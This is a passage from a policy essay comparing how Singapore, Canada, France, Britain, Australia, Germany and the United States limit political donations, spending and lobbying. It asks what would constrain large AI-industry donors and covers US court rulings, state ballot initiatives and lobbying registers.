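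Singapore has kept to this approach. Its later starter kit for testing generative AI applications is "a set of voluntary guidelines", according to *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* by EDB, the agency that promotes investment in Singapore. *Regional Round-Up*, a review of 2025 by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, describes a national preference for "voluntary, testable, and internationally aligned tools". In early 2026 the government added a model framework for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, according to the law firm Allen & Gledhill (2026).

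Companies have meanwhile stayed involved in IMDA's work. IMDA's *List of Participants in Sandbox* includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the 16 organisations in one of its trial programmes. Its *Full list of 2026 SG Digital Leaders* includes the people who run public policy for Meta in the region and for Amazon's cloud business in Singapore. Part of their job is to present their employers' views to governments.

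### Consultation or hidden influence?

Singapore's defenders can describe this as good government. Few officials anywhere knew how to test an AI system in 2022, and the companies did. IMDA named its partners, made the toolkit open source so that anyone could inspect it, and used principles consistent with those of the EU and the OECD. The government gave public reasons for waiting before it regulated. It also imposes binding rules on technology companies over illegal election advertising, so its lighter treatment of AI looks more like a choice than weakness. Some of the companies wanted more scrutiny. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, an Aicadium executive called outside testing laboratories an essential part of the AI industry, although a company that hoped to run such a laboratory would also have reason to say this.

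A critic would reply that the public knows who was consulted but not what they asked for. IMDA's announcement does not include the companies' comments on the toolkit or show what changed because of them. It lists no union or consumer group among those consulted or the premier members. Voluntary guidance does not have to go through Parliament as a bill does, so the select committee procedure that identifies participants does not apply. If a company had persuaded officials in 2022 that testing should remain optional, the public record would probably look the same.

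Nobody has shown that this is regulatory capture as Wei and colleagues define it. The government had its own reasons for light rules, since it wants AI investment and Temasek has money in the industry. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, said at the foundation's launch that the government was "a full participant of the AI revolution". When officials already want what the companies want, the companies need little lobbying, and even a complete lobbying register would show only a few friendly meetings.

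A lobbying register would be more useful if companies and the government ever disagreed, for example if ministers planned a compulsory safety test and then dropped it. Chong told Rice Media that journalists and campaigners in Britain catch politicians who fail to declare an interest. He thinks Singapore's press is not free enough to do that, so he suggests having an auditor, perhaps the Auditor-General, check officials' declarations.

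## How do other democracies cap political money, and what would stop a large AI donor?

Singapore limits what a campaign may spend but not what a citizen may give to it. Canada and France limit both and ban companies from funding parties. Britain, like Singapore, limits spending but not the size of donations, and Parliament is now deciding how far to change that. Australia has had no national limit on gifts or spending but will have both from 1 January 2027. Germany, the European Union's largest democracy, limits neither gifts nor spending.

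| Country | Who may give to a party | How much | What a party may spend | What a third-party campaigner may spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Citizens and permanent residents | C$1,775 a year to each party, and as much again to its candidates and local branches | About C$35 million in 2025 | About C$600,000 during the 2025 campaign |
| France | Citizens and residents | €7,500 a year to all parties together, plus €4,600 per election to candidates | The caps apply to candidates: €22.5 million for a presidential finalist in 2022 | No set figure, but nobody may buy election advertising for six months before the vote |
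| United Kingdom | People on an electoral register, companies that do business there, trade unions | No limit for residents | £54,010 per seat, or just over £34 million | About £700,000 |
| Australia (from 2027) | Anyone except foreign donors | A$50,000 a year to each recipient, A$1.6 million in all | A$90 million | A$11.25 million |
| Germany | Germans, other EU citizens and companies; other foreigners up to €1,000 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

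### Canada and France

Canada has banned donations from companies and unions to federal parties since 2007. A party would need almost 20,000 donors giving the legal maximum to fund a C$35 million campaign entirely from donations, so no single donor matters much. Taxpayers supply a good part of the money by refunding half the election expenses of any party that wins at least 2 per cent of the vote, and through a tax credit that returns three quarters of a donor's first C$400.

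A Canadian company may still register as a third-party campaigner and spend its own money. In the 2025 campaign it could spend C$600,000 in total, but only about C$5,000 of that in any one district, which would rule out anything like the campaign against Alex Bores in New York. When a Canadian election is held on its scheduled date, a second limit, about twice as high, covers the summer before the campaign.

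France does not need a spending cap for outsiders because it lets them buy so little. Its six-month ban covers commercial election advertising in print, on air and online, and companies may not give candidates money, goods or discounts at any time. But Nicolas Sarkozy's 2012 presidential campaign spent almost twice its limit and hid the excess by having his party pay for rallies under false invoices. The courts convicted him of illegal campaign financing, and he exhausted his appeals only in November 2025, 13 years after the election.

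### Britain

Britain has limited candidates' spending since 1883 and parties' spending since 2000, but it has never limited the size of a donation (Ryan 2026, *How might a cap on donations affect political party income*, House of Commons Library). Individual donors must be on a UK electoral register (UK government, *Flowchart of Donations Rules*). This excludes most foreigners who live abroad, but until this year British voters overseas could give as much as they liked.

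The party cap also covers only the 365 days before polling day and excludes the cost of the party's own staff, according to the Institute for Government's *How is election spending regulated in the UK?*. A party with a rich backer can therefore hire as many organisers as it wants and, in the early years of a parliament, spend without limit. Candidates have separate allowances, which in 2024 brought the combined limit for a party standing in every seat in Great Britain to about £46 million.

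Third-party campaigners face much tighter spending limits. *New spending limits for non-party campaigners*, a guide by the law firm Bates Wells, puts the limit for England at £586,548.60, or a tenth of that if the campaign aims to help a single party. A campaigner may spend at most £17,533.25 in any one constituency, and an organisation without a sufficient UK connection may spend £700 in total.

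These rules have not kept very large gifts out of British politics. Parties received £87 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to Geoghegan (2026), in *Donations cap time?*. Two cryptocurrency billionaires, Christopher Harborne and Ben Delo, each gave £36 million of it to Nigel Farage's party, Reform UK. Their combined £72 million is more than twice what the party may spend in the year before a general election. Seven donors gave 74 per cent of all private donations in the first nine months of 2026, according to Transparency International UK's *Just seven donors account for 74% of party donations this year* (2026). In 2015, donors who gave £1 million or more accounted for 1 per cent of the total.

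Both men had lived abroad for many years. In March 2026 the government announced that it would limit gifts from British voters overseas to £100,000 a year, backdated to 25 March. Reform recorded accepting the two gifts on 4 July. Two days later, ministers extended the limit to people who had recently moved to Britain. Farage and Reform say the gifts were lawful at the time.

The minister responsible told the parties in a letter that, without the backdating, donors would have had a reason to give large sums before the law took effect (Dixon, 2026, *The Rycroft Review*). If a gift takes an overseas voter over the limit, the party must return the whole gift, not just the excess. Whether that applies to Reform's £72 million depends on where each man was living and registered to vote after 25 March.

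The limit is part of the Representation of the People Bill, which the House of Commons passed by 411 votes to 102 on 2 September (Kieran 2026, *Is anybody gonna find out?*). The bill also bans cryptocurrency donations and raises the maximum fine for breaking the spending rules from £20,000 to £500,000. The government voted down an amendment that would have capped everybody's donations, according to *Lib Dems warn Burnham must “walk the walk” on cleaning up politics*, a press release from the Liberal Democrats, who proposed the amendment.

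Lord Blunkett, a Labour peer, has tabled a general cap on donations in the House of Lords, where the Bill was in committee in late November. Before he entered Parliament this year, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said he supported a cap. Ministers have so far only asked the Electoral Commission, which regulates party finance, to review the spending limits. Unless Lord Blunkett or his allies succeed, a rich person who has lived in Britain for years will still be able to give any amount.

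The Bill may also be hard to enforce. According to *Loose ends* (Kambo, 2026), the government has tabled almost 300 amendments to it, and the Commission told a parliamentary committee that it had little time to train parties and volunteers in the new rules.

### Australia

Australia's caps come from the *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Reform) Act 2025*, which the Labor government passed in February 2025 with the Liberal opposition's votes. The A$50,000 limit applies separately to each party branch, candidate or campaign group that a donor supports. Donors also face an overall limit and limits for each state and territory, according to the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) guide *What's changing*. The Act lowers the threshold for disclosing a donation to A$5,000, according to the AEC's *FAQs*.

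The rules were due to start on 1 July 2026. The government delayed them by six months after the Commission cited a by-election in the district of Farrer and asked for more time, according to AAP's *No by-elections please, AEC needs clear air for reforms*. Orr (2026), in *Australia's billionaire problem and the 'corruption of the democratic process'*, calls the wait since 2025 suspiciously convenient for the major parties, which could keep collecting unlimited gifts. The Commission's request is enough to explain the six-month delay, but not why the original start date was more than a year after the Act passed.

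Parliament changed the scheme again on 25 November 2026, before it had started. Independent MPs had objected that the amending bill would let established parties make more use of their investment income, according to EconoTimes' *Australia's Election-Finance Fight Centers on Party Investment Funds* (2026). The caps have not yet applied to a federal election, and the next is due in 2028.

### US$35 million in seven countries

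Suppose the founder of an AI company wants to put US$25 million into a national election, and the company wants to add US$10 million. To compare the rules fairly, assume that in each country the founder is a resident citizen and the company is local, locally owned and profitable. Currency conversions are approximate.

| Country | What the founder may do with US$25 million | What the company may do with US$10 million | What blocks the rest |
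|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Give about US$2,500 to each party and its candidates; spend about US$430,000 as a third-party campaigner | Give nothing; spend up to the same third-party limit | Contribution limit, company ban, third-party cap |
| France | Give about US$14,000 | Nothing | Contribution limit, company ban, advertising ban |
| United Kingdom | Give all of it to a party | Give all of it today; under the Bill, no more than a year's profit after tax | Nothing blocks the gift; the party cap limits its use |
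| Australia (from 2027) | Give about US$1.1 million a year; spend about US$7.5 million as a third-party campaigner | The same | Contribution limits, third-party cap |
| Germany | Give all of it | Give all of it | Nothing; the party must promptly report gifts above €35,000 |
| United States | Give all of it to a super PAC | Give all of it to a super PAC, unless it is a federal contractor | Nothing; the US$3,500 limit covers only gifts to candidates |
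| Singapore | Give all of it to a party | Give all of it to a party | Spending cap of about US$10.6 million for a full slate; a ban on outside advertising that no candidate has authorised |

The rules in France and Canada would block almost all of the founder's money. Their contribution limits depend on their caps on outside spending, because without those caps the founder would buy his own advertisements, as he would in the United States.

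Britain strictly caps what outsiders can spend, so the money would go to a party. The full US$35 million is about £26 million, all of which a party could lawfully spend on its national campaign. One AI company and its founder could therefore pay for three quarters of a British party's spending limit. Singapore's cap is so low that most of the founder's gift could not be spent on a campaign and would have to be kept for other uses.

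Australia would restrict a large AI donor less than its A$50,000 limit suggests. If the founder and the company registered as separate third-party campaigners, and the Commission accepted that they were acting independently, together they could probably spend close to half of the US$35 million on their own advertising. Australian law would still rule out a campaign as large as Leading the Future's, but it would allow one that no Canadian company could lawfully run.

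The example assumes that the founder is eligible to donate. Most people who own large stakes in AI companies are American, and an American living in California can give almost nothing to a party in any of these countries except the United States. For him, the rules on who may donate matter far more than the caps.

### Where the blocked money could go

A foreign owner can try to give through a local subsidiary. In late 2024, British newspapers reported that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, might give Reform UK up to US$100 million, and commentators noted that the British arm of his social network X could lawfully make the gift. Musk is not among the seven donors who dominated British party funding in 2026, but British law still allows gifts made this way.

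The Bill is meant to close this gap. A company will have to show a real connection to the UK or Ireland and may give no more than its after-tax profits in a year, according to *Protecting UK democracy from hostile actors and foreign interference* (2026), a post by MHCLG, the ministry in charge of election law. The profit test would bar a loss-making AI start-up from giving anything, however rich its investors. It would restrict a large group less, because the group has some control over how much profit its British subsidiary records. Canada and France avoid this problem by banning donations from all companies.

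Issue advertising, which argues for a policy without asking anyone to vote, is harder to limit. Britain's third-party rules apply only in the year before an election, and only to material that people could reasonably regard as intended to help particular parties or candidates, including those who support a particular policy. A campaign for lighter AI rules two years before an election would face no spending limit. However, Britain bans political advertising on television and radio at all times, so the campaign would have to use newspapers, billboards and the internet.

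Once a campaign begins, Canada counts issue advertisements towards the third-party limit if a party or candidate is associated with the issue, but it does not count them in the summer before the campaign. Australia will count electoral spending from 1 January 2027, according to the AEC's *Transitional Rules for funding and disclosure*, so campaigners will have no period of uncounted electoral spending between then and the 2028 election. Advertisements will count only if they are about how people should vote.

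None of the seven countries limits funding for think tanks. The best-documented British case is the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister. Larry Ellison co-founded Oracle, which supplies data centres to OpenAI. His foundation gave the institute US$130 million between 2021 and 2023 and pledged another US$218 million, according to a 2025 investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and Geoghegan's website, Democracy for Sale. The total is more than seven times what a British party may spend nationally in an election year. The institute advises governments on technology and has urged British ministers to make it easier for AI companies to train models on copyrighted work.

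Former employees told the reporters that the institute had promoted Oracle's products to governments it was advising. The institute denied acting on Oracle's behalf and said it works with the company to help poorer countries improve their public services. The investigation did not establish that Ellison's money changed any British law, and much of the institute's work is abroad. But Ellison's foundation was free to become the main funder of an institute whose staff talk to British ministers, although he, as an American, could not lawfully have given a British party more than £500.

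Britain does not cap donations from its own residents and would have refused Ellison's money in any case, so his gifts were not a response to a cap. They are better evidence of how much a donor can spend outside party politics than of money moving there when a limit blocks it. RUSI's *Democracy’s Weakest Link*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, warns that foreign states already use think tanks, lobbyists and universities in this way, often through shell companies and trusts. It recommends that parties disclose the ultimate owner behind every donation. With a similar rule for policy institutes, ministers would at least know who was paying for their advice.

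An AI founder could also buy a newspaper. British law does not treat a newspaper's articles as campaign spending, so its owner could argue for lighter AI rules every day until the polls closed. The *Spectator*, a political magazine owned by GB News investor Paul Marshall, paid Reform £50,000 in sponsorship last quarter, and Palantir paid the party £18,000. Such sponsorship is on the public record, but it is worth far less to a party than the support a sympathetic newspaper could offer.

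### Do caps protect the parties that write them?

In Australia, the main complaint about the new caps is that they favour the parties that voted for them. Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, agrees that limiting private money is reasonable in principle. But he objects in The Point's *Changes to Australian election laws have a major party skew* (2026) that a large party can divide gifts and spending among its several registered branches. In theory, a donor could give A$50,000 a year to each of a party's nine branches, A$450,000 in all, but only A$50,000 to an independent.

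The spending caps raise a similar problem. A candidate for the House of Representatives may spend up to A$800,000 in her district. A press release on Medianet (2025) argued that all of an independent's posters and advertisements would count towards that limit, but material promoting a major party's brand would not. The party could therefore advertise heavily in the independent's district under its national cap of A$90 million.

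The Act also increased public funding for parties and sitting MPs. According to court papers that Browne cites, if the new rules had applied at the 2025 election, Labor would have received another A$18 million from taxpayers and the Liberals another A$14 million, more than they would have lost in donations. Three independents, Nicolette Boele, Sophie Scamps and Allegra Spender, would have been between A$447,000 and A$746,000 worse off.

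The government disclosed these figures because two former independent members of parliament, Rex Patrick and Zoe Daniel, have challenged the Act in the High Court. They argue that it breaches the freedom of political communication that the court has found implied in the constitution. The case was still open in late October.

Supporters of the caps can answer that unlimited money does not help ordinary newcomers either. Clive Palmer, a mining billionaire, put about A$117 million of his company's money into his own party around the 2022 election, more than an independent could raise. Many of the independents also relied on wealthy backers. Climate 200's *The Federal Elections Fighting Fund* says that the major parties rewrote the rules to "rig elections", but Climate 200 raises money for independents and benefits if large gifts stay legal.

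Evidence from Britain answers the objection better. Models by the Electoral Commission and Transparency International UK suggest that a general cap on donations would by itself cost the Conservatives and Labour the most, because they have the highest incomes and rely heavily on large gifts, according to Ryan. Reform would have lost a similar share in 2024 and 2025, and smaller parties would be noticeably affected only if the cap were below £100,000 a year. The models cannot predict how donors would respond, and a party that lost its large donors might find many smaller ones.

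If that is right, most of the unfairness in Australia comes from the way the Act treats branches and from the extra public money. Parliament could keep the caps and fix both problems by giving each party one limit, however many branches it has, and by giving newcomers public funding on the same terms as sitting members. But the parties that would have to pass these changes benefit from the current rules, so a High Court ruling may be more likely to bring them about.

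## Why can the United States not simply adopt such caps?

Congress adopted such caps in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. It limited what federal candidates could spend on their campaigns and allowed outsiders to spend only $1,000 a year for or against any one candidate. In January 1976 the Supreme Court struck down both caps because the First Amendment to the US constitution protects freedom of speech. Later rulings have built on that decision, and the latest, in June 2026, removed one of the few remaining spending limits.

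### Why the Court protects spending

The Supreme Court based its 1976 ruling in *Buckley v. Valeo* on the fact that reaching a large audience costs money, whether for leaflets, a hall or airtime. A spending cap therefore limits how many people a speaker can reach and how much he can tell them. The justices compared such a cap to letting a motorist drive as far as he liked on a single tank of petrol.

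The justices thought a contribution limit restricted speech less than a spending limit did. A donor shows support by giving at all, and a bigger gift adds little to that message. A very large gift can also be a disguised bribe. The Court therefore upheld a limit of $1,000 per election on gifts to a candidate, which has since risen to $3,500.

The government argued that the spending caps prevented corruption, but the Court answered that an outsider who doesn't coordinate with a candidate is badly placed to strike a bargain with him, since the candidate may find the advertising useless or even harmful. The government also argued that the caps gave citizens a more equal say in elections. The Court called the idea of restricting some people's speech to strengthen the voices of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

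Singapore defends its cap as a way to keep the playing field level, a reason American courts would reject. Canada's Supreme Court accepted that reason in Harper v. Canada (2004), when it upheld spending limits for third-party campaigners, partly to keep wealthy voices from drowning out the rest.

*Buckley* left in place a ban on companies and unions spending their own funds on federal campaigns. Citizens United, a conservative non-profit corporation, challenged the ban because it wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), five of the nine justices struck down the ban, though companies still may not give to candidates. The majority reasoned that if independent spending by a person does not corrupt candidates, the same spending by a company doesn't either. They added that influence over officials and access to them are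 not corruption, which excludes most of what Thompson calls institutional corruption.

Two months later, the federal appeals court in Washington decided *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. Until then, a committee that bought independent advertisements could accept at most $5,000 a year from each donor. The judges held that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can the donations that pay for it, and their ruling created the super PAC. Other courts followed, but the Supreme Court has never reviewed the ruling (Bangor Daily News, 2025), so the legal form of Leading the Future, a super PAC, still rests on the appeals court's reasoning.

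In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down the limit on one donor's total gifts to all federal candidates and parties, which was $123,200 per two-year cycle. It held that limits may target only quid pro quo corruption or its appearance, so Congress can't limit donations just because donors hope for gratitude or access. An AI investor can now give $7,000 to one candidate in every congressional race, about $3.3 million in total.

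### The 2026 ruling on party spending

Until this year, the United States limited how much parties could spend in consultation with their candidates. In 2024 the limit ranged from $61,800 to $123,600 for a House candidate and reached up to $3.7 million for a Senate candidate, according to CBS News. It was meant to stop donors who had already given a candidate the maximum from passing more through the party.

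The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the House Republicans' campaign committee, J.D. Vance and another politician sued in 2022 to challenge limits on political party spending. The Justice Department agreed with them and declined to defend the law, so lawyers for the Democratic Party defended it, telling the Court that "the potential for actual or apparent corruption is obvious", according to OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026).

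On 30 June 2026 the Court struck down the limits on coordinated party expenditures by six votes to three in *NRSC v. FEC*. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court held that two other rules already stop donors from evading the limit on gifts to candidates. Gifts that a donor directs through the party to a particular candidate count as gifts to that candidate, and parties must publish what they receive and spend. The Court also overruled a 2001 decision that had accepted "undue influence" as a reason for limits. Undue influence is what most critics of AI money fear, but American lawmakers can no longer cite it as grounds for limiting campaign finance.

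The ruling does little for AI donors directly. Each party has three national committees, and one person may give each of them $44,300 a year, so over a two-year cycle:

$44,300 × 3 × 2 = $265,800

The party may now spend all of that in consultation with a single House candidate, although the donor is not allowed to tell it to. Even so, Greg Brockman alone gave Leading the Future nearly 50 times as much. Companies still cannot give to the parties' federal campaigns. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), a law firm's note, predicts that power will shift towards the national parties. If so, candidates may need super PACs slightly less.

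Only the Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment can now make a cap like Canada's or Singapore's lawful. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. In a 2014 Senate vote, 54 senators supported such an amendment, too few even to end debate.

### The case for the present rules

Defenders of these rulings argue that members of Congress would be setting limits on campaigns against themselves, and might write the limits to favour the large parties, as critics say Australia's parliament did. Outside groups can also raise subjects that both parties would rather avoid. Without the two AI networks, voters would have heard less about AI regulation.

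Caps also require someone to decide which messages count as campaigning. When the Court first heard *Citizens United*, the government's lawyer conceded that the law could in principle cover a book, if a corporation paid for it and it urged people to vote for a candidate. Congress had avoided the worst of this by exempting newspapers and broadcasters. But the exemption meant that a rich person could buy a newspaper and praise a candidate in it every day, while a company could not buy one advertisement for the same candidate. The majority saw no principled way to distinguish media companies from other companies that want to speak.

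A limit on gifts to groups also favors billionaires over people of ordinary means. Since *Buckley*, a billionaire has been free to spend any sum on his own advertisements, whereas people of ordinary means have to pool their money to be heard at all, and the limit restricts that pooling. Dinner Table Action, a conservative committee in Maine with hundreds of members, makes this argument against the state's cap. Its director, Alex Titcomb, told The Maine Wire (2025) that the case concerned a right "to join together and speak about elections". The group's lawyer objected that Maine left party leaders free to raise unlimited sums.

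Defenders also think voters can judge advertising for themselves. South Carolina's voters learned who was paying for Darline Graham's campaign and elected her opponent. A donor who buys a lawmaker's vote with a super PAC gift commits bribery, so prosecutors can charge the donor without limiting anyone else's speech.

This last argument is the weakest. In *Buckley* itself, the Court allowed contribution limits because it reasoned that bribery laws catch only the most blatant attempts to buy official action. The Court has since narrowed bribery law in *McDonnell* and *Snyder*, so prosecutors can now prosecute less conduct than they could in 1976.

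The claim that independent spending cannot corrupt is also hard to reconcile with an opinion Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote seven months before *Citizens United*. A coal executive had spent about $3 million to help elect a judge in West Virginia, mostly through an outside group, while his company was appealing a $50 million verdict. In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal* (2009), Kennedy held that the risk of bias was so serious that the judge had to step aside. In *Citizens United*, which he also wrote, he distinguished the earlier case because its remedy was to remove the judge, not to limit speech. The distinction is legally consistent, but in drawing it Kennedy conceded that a large independent gift can create a debt of gratitude.

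The arguments about incumbents and censorship are much stronger, but they are reasons to set a cap carefully, and Canada has done so without shutting down debate. American judges do not consider whether a particular cap is fair, because they reject equality as a reason for having one.

### Maine's challenge to the super PAC

Maine's voters tried to reverse *SpeechNow* in their own state. In November 2024 almost 75 per cent of them approved a $5,000 annual limit on what any person or organisation may give to a super PAC, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al*. A federal judge blocked the law in July 2025. The appeals court in Boston heard the case on 29 July 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*) and had apparently not ruled by early December.

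Lessig helped to bring about the measure, and his argument for it accepts *Citizens United*. Under *Buckley*, if a group plans its advertisements with a candidate, the law treats the spending as a contribution and limits it, so a group and a candidate who obey the law can't trade advertising for favours. Lessig (2026) argues in *If not now, when?* that the judges in *SpeechNow* overlooked the donor. This rule does not cover donors, and no federal rule stops a donor from talking to a candidate. He can promise $10 million to the super PAC that supports her, discuss what he wants from her, and then write the cheque, all without the super PAC speaking to her.

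Lessig's logic seems right, but the challengers' best reply is that every appeals court to decide the question has disagreed with him, as they note in their complaint, quoted in The Maine Wire (2025). The trial judge accepted, by Lessig's account, that large gifts to super PACs can corrupt, but she held that *Citizens United* prevented her from acting on it. *NRSC v. FEC* may help either side. Its majority assumed that contribution limits are a legitimate defence against corruption, but insisted that they be no broader than necessary.

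The Maine law has two large gaps as a check on AI donors. It covers only candidates for state and local office, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, so it would not have affected any of the 68 congressional seats on which AI super PACs spent money. A billionaire could also still buy advertisements in his own name, though he would lose the help of a professional political operation and be publicly identified with the attack.

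A victory in the Supreme Court would matter far more than the state law itself. The federal limit of $5,000 a year on gifts to political committees is still law, and courts refuse to apply it to super PACs only because of the *SpeechNow* ruling. If the justices rejected that ruling, the limit could apply to super PACs without a vote in Congress. The four people who gave Leading the Future $75 million could then have given it at most $40,000 in total over the two-year cycle.

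### Montana's attempt to redefine the company

Montana chose a different legal theory. On 3 November 2026 its voters approved Initiative 194, known as the Montana Plan, by 65 per cent to 34. It relies on the fact that companies exist only because state law creates them. Tom Moore of the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, whose work helped inspire the initiative, argues that *Citizens United* protects the speech of companies that have the power to spend on politics, but does not require states to grant that power (Mabie 2026, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*).

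The initiative withholds the power to spend on politics from every "artificial person", a term that covers companies, unions, trade associations and non-profits. It also applies to out-of-state bodies authorised to do business in Montana, and a body that spends on politics anyway loses its corporate privileges, including the limited liability that protects its owners from its debts (Ballotpedia). News companies are exempt. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it.

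Several non-profits and the state Republican Party sued on election night, before the Associated Press had called the result. The state's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, then said his office would not defend the measure (Ambarian (2026), in *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*), and its sponsors asked the court to let them defend it (O’Brien (2026), in *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban on corporate*).

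Supporters of the Montana initiative must contend with a passage in *Citizens United*, where the majority wrote that a state cannot require corporations to give up First Amendment rights in exchange for corporate advantages. The initiative's forfeiture clause looks a lot like such a requirement. Supporters answer that a corporation cannot give up a power the state never granted it. A commentator quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United* thinks "even this Supreme Court would have some qualms" about turning company law into a constitutional matter. But the Court has ruled against Montana before. In 2012 it struck down the state's century-old ban on corporate election spending without hearing oral argument, and a ban that voters approved later that year was struck down in 2013. Federal law also overrides state rules on the financing of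 federal elections, so the initiative could fail for congressional races even if it survived for state ones.

If Initiative 194 survives, it will restrict the AI networks unevenly. Anthropic and Public First Action could not pay for election spending in Montana because both are corporate bodies. Leading the Future's largest donors are individuals, whom the initiative leaves free to spend. Whether American Mission could again spend $590,000 on a Montana candidate would depend on its legal structure. A supporter writing in the Missoula Current (2026) promised a Maine-style cap on super PACs as the next step, in effect admitting that the initiative does not deal with billionaires.

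Hawaii's legislature passed a similar law in May 2026, and it too is in court. Moore says leaders from dozens of other states have asked about the idea.

A second Maine law bans election spending by companies in which a foreign government owns 5 per cent or more. Gulf state funds have invested in several AI companies, though perhaps not enough to reach that threshold. In any case, a federal judge permanently blocked important parts of the law this autumn, according to *Free Speech For People’s Statement on the Federal District Court of Maine’s* (Erikson, 2026).

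### What Congress could do without a fight over the First Amendment

**Disclosure.** Eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules in *Citizens United*, and the majority in *NRSC v. FEC* relied on them. The rules don't yet cover donors who give to a non-profit that then gives to a super PAC. Since 2010 Democrats in Congress have repeatedly proposed to close this gap, and Republican senators have blocked them. In its statement *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, the reform group Issue One asks Congress to make political advertisers name their donors before election day.

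Such a rule would have revealed who else funded Public First Action's $80 million and who paid for Build American AI. It would have added little about the Leading the Future super PAC, whose main donors are already public. In 2021 the Court struck down a California requirement that charities report their major donors to the state, so Congress would face less legal risk if its rule covered only money for elections and not, for instance, every gift to a think tank.

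Under *Buckley*, a government may offer candidates public campaign money on the condition that they accept a spending cap. This is the only kind of spending cap American law allows, and candidates can refuse it. Barack Obama turned down the public grant for the 2008 presidential election because he could raise far more privately, and no major-party nominee has taken it in any later election.

Newer schemes multiply small gifts. New York City adds $8 for every $1 that a resident gives to a candidate for mayor, up to $250, so a $250 gift is worth $2,250 to the campaign. In 2021 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have matched gifts of up to $200 to congressional candidates at six to one, but it failed in the Senate. Under that formula, a candidate with 10,000 donors giving $200 each would have had:

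$2 million + (6 × $2 million) = $14 million

With that, Alex Bores would not have needed Public First's help to answer the $8.1 million that Think Big spent against him. It would not have reduced the attacks, and the government could not legally have given him more money in response as they grew. Arizona used to give publicly funded candidates extra money when an opponent or outside group outspent them, but in 2011 the Supreme Court held that this penalised those opponents and groups for speaking.

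Seattle mails every eligible resident four $25 vouchers to give to candidates for city office. Candidates who take them must accept lower contribution limits and a spending cap. A property tax pays for the scheme, which Washington state's Supreme Court upheld in 2019. That same year, Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business committee that supported seven candidates for the city council, and most of them lost. Their losses probably owe more to a backlash against Amazon than to the vouchers, but the voucher money meant that the candidates Amazon opposed could afford to campaign.

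Matching funds and vouchers serve Lessig's aim of giving politicians someone other than large donors to depend on. A super PAC could still frighten an incumbent by threatening to spend $8 million against them, but a challenger or reformer could expect to have the money to reply.

**Conflict-of-interest rules.** In *Nevada Commission on Ethics v. Carrigan* (2011), the Court held unanimously that a legislator has no free-speech right to vote on a matter in which he has a conflict, because his vote belongs to his office. Congress could therefore ban its members from owning shares in AI companies, or make them abstain from votes that affect their investments. It could hardly make them abstain whenever a super PAC had supported them, since a hostile group could then disqualify a legislator by advertising in his favour, and his constituents would lose their vote on the issue.

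Congress already bans federal contractors from giving to candidates, parties and political committees. In 2015 a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the ban on gifts to candidates and parties. The ban matters here because several AI companies sell to the government, but it does not cover their founders or gifts to non-profits that aren't political committees.

### Who enforces the rules that remain

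These rules depend on the FEC, which has six seats and needs four votes to open an investigation or penalise anyone. It lost its quorum in spring 2025, after two Republican members resigned and President Trump fired a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub. On 7 December 2026 it still had only two commissioners, both Democrats, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The Senate was due to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, and seemed likely to confirm them.

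Until that day, Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, had never operated under a regulator able to punish it. The Commission's staff kept publishing campaign finance reports, which is why the public knows as much as it does about the AI networks. But the Commission could not act on Campaign Legal Center's complaint about Think Big and its Delaware suppliers.

A quorum would not by itself make the Commission effective. If it had two members from each party, any one of them could block an investigation, because opening one takes four votes. The agency often deadlocked even when all its seats were filled. It has a backlog of more than 300 cases, and about a third are close to the five-year limit after which it can't seek civil penalties. It is also losing experienced staff. Cases about AI spending in 2026 would not expire until 2031, so commissioners have good reason to leave them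 until later.

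## Do lobbying registers and revolving-door rules limit influence over AI policy?

American courts have upheld lobbying rules more readily than spending caps. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring lobbyists to register and report their spending, and in 1995 Congress replaced it with a stronger one. The European Union, Canada and Ireland also keep registers, while Singapore has none. None of these jurisdictions limits how much a company may spend on lobbying or how often it may meet a minister. Registers let the public see some of this contact, and revolving-door rules make some former officials wait before they lobby their old colleagues.

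### Four registers

Suppose the company that wants to be rid of the safety test sends its head of policy to see a minister. In Ireland, that one meeting requires the company to register if it has more than ten employees. In Canada, the company must register once its staff together spend eight hours lobbying in four weeks. The Commissioner of Lobbying lowered that threshold from 32 hours in January 2026. In the United States, the head of policy counts as a lobbyist only if she makes more than one contact and spends at least a fifth of her working time over three months on lobbying. The EU does not require lobbyists to register, but its commissioners and their senior officials are supposed to meet only those who have.

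| | United States | European Union | Canada | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Lobbying Disclosure Act 1995 | Transparency Register, under a 2021 agreement between the EU institutions | Lobbying Act, in force since 2008 | Regulation of Lobbying Act 2015 |
| Who must register | Employers of a lobbyist who spend over $16,000 a quarter; lobbying firms paid over $3,500 a quarter by a client | Nobody, but unregistered lobbyists lose access | Paid consultants from the first contact; companies above eight hours in four weeks | Paid lobbyists and employers of more than ten people, from the first contact |
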